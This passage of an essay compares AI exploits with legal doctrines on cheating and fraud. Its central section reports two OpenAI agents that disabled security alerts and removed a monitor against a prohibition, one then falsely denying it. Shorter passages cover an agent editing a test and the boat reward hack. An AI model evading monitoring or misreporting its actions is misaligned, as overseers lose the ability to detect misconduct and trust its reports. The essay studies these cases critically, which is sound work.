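| Did the system behave badly? | No, it broke no rule and couldn't have known what people wanted | It depends on what the agent had permission to do, why it made the edit and whether it told the user | Permission, awareness and reasons |
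| Who answers for it? | OpenAI | Perhaps the author of a faulty test, the deployer that let the agent change it, or the developer that trained the habit | Who could have prevented it |

OpenAI couldn't use the boat as a racer, but reprimanding the boat would make no sense. In the case of the edited test, the user can keep the code and still fairly complain about how the agent behaved. None of the five criteria for an exploit concerns who could have prevented it, so answering the third question requires further facts, such as who knew that the test was faulty. That question is easy to answer for the boat only because OpenAI trained the agent, ran it and chose the reward.

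### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI said that two of its agents, both doing routine coding work, had weakened the systems it uses to catch misbehaving agents. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the first agent had been told not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat. On October 3, it treated this instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The second agent, whose case came to light on October 6, was moving a program to a new set-up and removed the program's monitor to match a reference version. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

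Neither agent was trying to raise a score in the usual sense, so "exploit" fits these cases loosely at best. The three questions still apply, and the first is easy to answer because OpenAI had good reason to restore the monitoring whatever the agents' motives were.

The second question is harder, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour yet. It says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, where an agent continues a task when it should have stopped or asked. It is also considering whether the models tend to evade monitoring in particular.

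Several criteria support calling the behaviour misconduct. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that the second agent crossed a stated boundary, because another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. Both agents also considered keeping the safeguards before weakening them. The first decided that the ban on messages didn't cover security alerts, and a subagent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them, but the first agent then changed its mind. It later told the researcher only that no messages had been sent, and didn't mention that it had weakened the safeguards.

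Other facts support over-persistence. The first agent faced a monitor that had stalled mid-job. The monitor kept recording its findings after the agent silenced the alerts, and an agent trying to hide something would have had a reason to stop the recording too. The second agent passed its work to a subagent with a looser instruction, to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both took this as permission to remove the monitoring. Zorz mentions nothing else that either agent was trying to conceal.

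Over-persistence explains the removal of the monitor much better than it explains the false denial. The work was finished by the time of the denial, and the agent had only the user's approval to lose by answering honestly. The denial may not have been a lie, because models sometimes misreport their own work without any sign of a motive. But together with the explicit prohibition, it makes the second case look considerably worse than the first.

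Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation, at least for the first agent, even though OpenAI had earlier found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. The first agent remembered its instruction but applied it too widely.

Over-persistence can also be misconduct. "Benign" describes a possible motive, and a good motive doesn't make the act acceptable. An electrician who bypasses a safety switch to finish a job on time may have no wish to evade inspection, but has still behaved badly. The blogger thezvi made a similar point about an earlier OpenAI disclosure, describing a model getting round its restrictions to complete a task as "the most classic alignment failure of all".

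The motive still matters for deciding what to fix. OpenAI plans to test models on paired tasks, rerun the agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. One useful pair might have an agent match reference code that lacks a safety monitor in one task and an ordinary component of similar size in the other. If agents dropped both equally often, OpenAI would need to teach them when to stop and ask. If they dropped the monitor much more often, OpenAI would have a more serious problem.

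OpenAI can answer the third question without knowing the motive. It developed the models, deployed them and employed the people who set the tasks. Zorz reports that neither incident received the highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, and that no automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent launched software with monitoring turned off, and it acknowledged a gap in enforcing its monitoring requirements. The company was responsible for that gap even if both agents made innocent mistakes.

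Responsibility is harder to assign when the AI developer and the deployer are different companies. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells software developers to have the user or operator responsible for a task review what the agent did after monitoring stops a run. It warns that monitoring can miss problems or notice a harmful action only after the agent has finished it, and it advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. This is sensible advice, and a deployer that ignores it should bear some of the blame. But an AI developer has an interest in giving its customers more of the responsibility, so its guidance can't settle how much they should have.

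Sometimes a task's writer contributes to the problem without doing anything wrong. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that found an improvement while working on a public benchmark. It had instructions to report the results only in the company's chat, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions instead. The writers of the public instructions could hardly have known about a private restriction at OpenAI. Terminal-Bench's makers, by contrast, could have checked whether the answers to the telecom task were online, though they did tell agents not to look for them.

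### How courts decide without a definition

Courts also have to decide whether an ingenious way of winning was cheating. *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2017, concerned Phil Ivey, a professional gambler who won about £7.7 million at a London casino over two days in 2012. He was playing Punto Banco, a game of chance in which people bet on which of two hands will win. The casino normally has an advantage of a little over 1%.

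The pattern on the backs of the casino's cards differed very slightly between the two long edges. Ivey's companion, Cheung Yin Sun, pretended to be superstitious and asked the croupier to turn "good" cards one way and the others another way after each hand. The croupier did not know why this mattered. By the end, the most valuable cards pointed one way and the rest the other. Ivey asked to keep the same cards, and a machine shuffled them without turning any round.

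He could now tell whether the next card was a 7, 8 or 9, any of which would make one of the hands more likely to win. While the croupier was still sorting the cards, such a card had come up on 8 of his 23 bets on that hand. Over the next five runs through the cards, it came up on 105 of 127. Played perfectly, this method gives a gambler an advantage of about 6.5% over the casino.

The casino refused to pay, and Ivey sued. He never touched the cards, told the court frankly what he had done, and sincerely believed it wasn't cheating. All five Supreme Court judges ruled against him.

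Both sides accepted that their contract included an unwritten promise not to cheat, so the outcome depended largely on what counts as cheating. Lord Hughes, who gave the judgment, thought it would be "very unwise to attempt a definition". He wrote that cheating normally involves a deliberate act to gain an advantage that is objectively improper, given the nature of the game and its formal and informal rules. A jury decides whether an act fits that description, or a judge does if there is no jury. Deception can't be the test, because a runner who trips a rival cheats without deceiving anyone, and a bridge player may mislead opponents with an unusual discard without cheating.

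Lord Hughes used a comparison instead of a definition. He reasoned that nobody would doubt Ivey had cheated if he had secretly got hold of the cards and rearranged them himself, and that Ivey had achieved the same thing through the croupier. He left open whether just noticing the flaw in the cards and betting accordingly would have been cheating. A similar comparison could help with AI systems. An agent that switches off a proof checker has arranged its own success, whereas the boat only took advantage of targets that reappeared anyway.

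Ivey's lawyers argued that cheating requires dishonesty, and that a man who sincerely thought his play was legitimate couldn't have been dishonest. The UK Supreme Court rejected both claims. Criminal courts had required that defendants realised ordinary people would consider their behaviour dishonest, but the Supreme Court abandoned that requirement. It said a jury should first work out what the person believed about the facts, and then judge the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people.

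On this approach, a visitor who doesn't pay the bus fare isn't dishonest if buses are free in their country and they think the same is true here. Someone who thinks it's fine to steal from a bookmaker has no such excuse. OpenAI's first agent resembles the visitor if it really misunderstood how far the ban on messages extended. The second resembles the thief if it knew about the prohibition and decided that matching the reference code was more important. The first comparison is imperfect, though, because the agent had reached the correct interpretation and then abandoned it. Lord Hughes remarked that our capacity to persuade ourselves that our actions are excusable "knows few bounds".

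Parliament used a list of considerations for tax avoidance in the Finance Act 2013. Under the Act's general anti-abuse rule, an arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax rules. The considerations include whether the results fit the purpose of those rules, whether the scheme involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether its users meant to exploit a shortcoming. These are close to some of the criteria for an exploit, and the Act makes none of them necessary or sufficient.

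The tax authority has to prove its case to a tribunal or court, which must consider any opinion from an independent advisory panel. The repetition of "reasonable" protects taxpayers in contested cases, because a judge who disapproves of a scheme must still allow it if others could reasonably think it acceptable. Benchmark makers could adopt the same policy and cancel a score only when no reasonable reviewer would defend the run.

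US prosecutors charged Avraham Eisenberg with more specific offences after he took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange run by software. In 2022 he drove up the price of Mango's token, which raised the value of his collateral, and then borrowed against it. The US Department of Justice announced that a jury had convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the convictions for commodities fraud and market manipulation and acquitted him of wire fraud.

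The first two failed because of where prosecutors brought the case. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors hadn't sufficiently connected the trading to New York. So the decision doesn't show that the trading was legitimate.

The acquittal for wire fraud is more relevant to exploits, because it concerned what Eisenberg told Mango by using its software. The judge found he had made no false statement. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge noted that Mango had no terms of service and that its software had measured the actual value of the collateral. Pressing a button marked "borrow" didn't commit Eisenberg to repaying anything, because the label could just as well have been "access collateral".

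Prosecutors appealed, and in a December 2025 filing that DL News quotes, they argued that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest. The offence had much more definite conditions than cheating, but the two sides still disagreed about what "borrow" ordinarily means.

The judge didn't accept as a general rule that anything the software allows is permitted. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that Mango's design could help determine what its users should expect from one another, but was irrelevant to the effects of Eisenberg's trading on other exchanges. Similarly, a benchmark's makers can let an agent do anything inside a test environment, but they can't permit it to interfere with somebody else's computer.

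### What an open standard costs

Open-ended standards give people less warning of what they may not do. Nathaniel Chastain, a manager at the online marketplace OpenSea, bought digital collectibles he knew the site was about to feature, then sold them at a profit. As DLA Piper (2025) recounts, the judge told the jury that it could find a scheme to defraud if his conduct "departed from traditional notions of fundamental honesty and fair play". The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three months in prison.

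An appeals court vacated the convictions in July 2025. The law firm Steptoe explains that the jury instructions had let jurors convict the defendant for breaching vague social conventions, and had treated confidential information as property even if it had no commercial value. A developer could make a similar complaint if a regulator fined it because reviewers thought its model had behaved improperly.

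Chastain faced prison, while Ivey lost only his winnings and got back his £1 million deposit. This difference suggests that courts could use open standards to decide whether a result stands and more precise rules to decide whether to punish someone. But English criminal courts also leave dishonesty undefined, and Lord Hughes thought that juries had generally coped well. American and English law seem to differ on how much warning a defendant needs.

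Hindsight is another problem. The casino routinely investigated large wins, and nobody there had heard of Ivey's technique until its investigators worked it out from video recordings. If he had used it and lost, they might never have looked. Benchmark makers who examine only surprisingly high scores will miss failed attempts at cheating and may become too suspicious of legitimate successes like Move 37. They can reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of ordinary runs under the same rule and, in close cases, hiding the score from the reviewers.

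An open standard also leaves room for self-serving labels. Ivey called his technique "advantage play", but Lord Hughes replied that the label "asks, rather than answers, the question" of whether it was legitimate. "Benign over-persistence" also leaves that question open when the company that built the agent chooses the label. OpenAI did reveal the false denial and admit that it couldn't explain the behaviour, so it wasn't only presenting itself in the best light. Still, outsiders would have more reason to trust the classification if someone without a stake in it had seen the evidence. Publishing borderline cases would also let outsiders check how the company applies its labels.

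More precise rules would reduce all three problems, but they could also encourage behaviour that narrowly avoids breaking them. Parliament faced this difficulty in the Gaming Act of 1664, which listed fraud, deceit and several other ways of winning unfairly, then added any "ill practice whatsoever". The difficulty is especially serious for AI systems because training can search for gaps in a rule far more persistently than most people would. For example, when Luo and colleagues blocked one route to protected information, another remained open.

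However, the October cases show that general standards can also fail. Zorz reports that OpenAI already expected its automatic reviewer to block attempts to bypass security measures. After the two incidents, OpenAI added specific instructions about monitoring. The general standard should have covered both cases, but a specific rule is easier for a reviewer to apply and harder for an agent to reinterpret. Developers have good reason to use both, with precise rules for known dangers and a general standard for the rest. When only the general standard applies, they can cancel the result and repair the gap without proving misconduct.

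### How an AI agent differs from a gambler

The legal comparison is limited because an AI model is not a legal person. Unlike Ivey, it can't make a contract, sue for winnings or lose them, and a court can't fine or imprison it. If OpenAI concludes that an agent behaved badly, it can retrain the model or restrict what it may do, but any compensation has to come from a person or a company. Finding that the model misbehaved therefore doesn't answer the third question, and it would be a mistake to let a company avoid responsibility by blaming its agent.

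Ivey's responsibility for what the croupier did is also a poor guide to a developer's responsibility for an agent. Ivey planned the trick and used her to carry it out, whereas OpenAI didn't plan for its agents to weaken their monitoring and had the most to lose if they succeeded. It makes more sense to ask whether a developer or deployer took reasonable precautions, given what it knew about similar behaviour. After October 2026, no developer can reasonably claim it had no warning that agents might treat a routine instruction as permission to disable a safeguard.

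The evidence also differs, because the trial judge could question Ivey and decide that he was sincere, while a model's explanation of its own conduct is much weaker evidence, as the second agent's denial shows. But OpenAI can restart an agent from the same point many times and change one instruction at a time, whereas nobody could replay Ivey's evening at the casino. This could show whether an explicit prohibition makes a difference, or whether the agent denies what it did only when the user seems likely to object. These experiments would provide the best evidence, but outsiders usually can't run them without help from the developer, which has the most to lose from the results.
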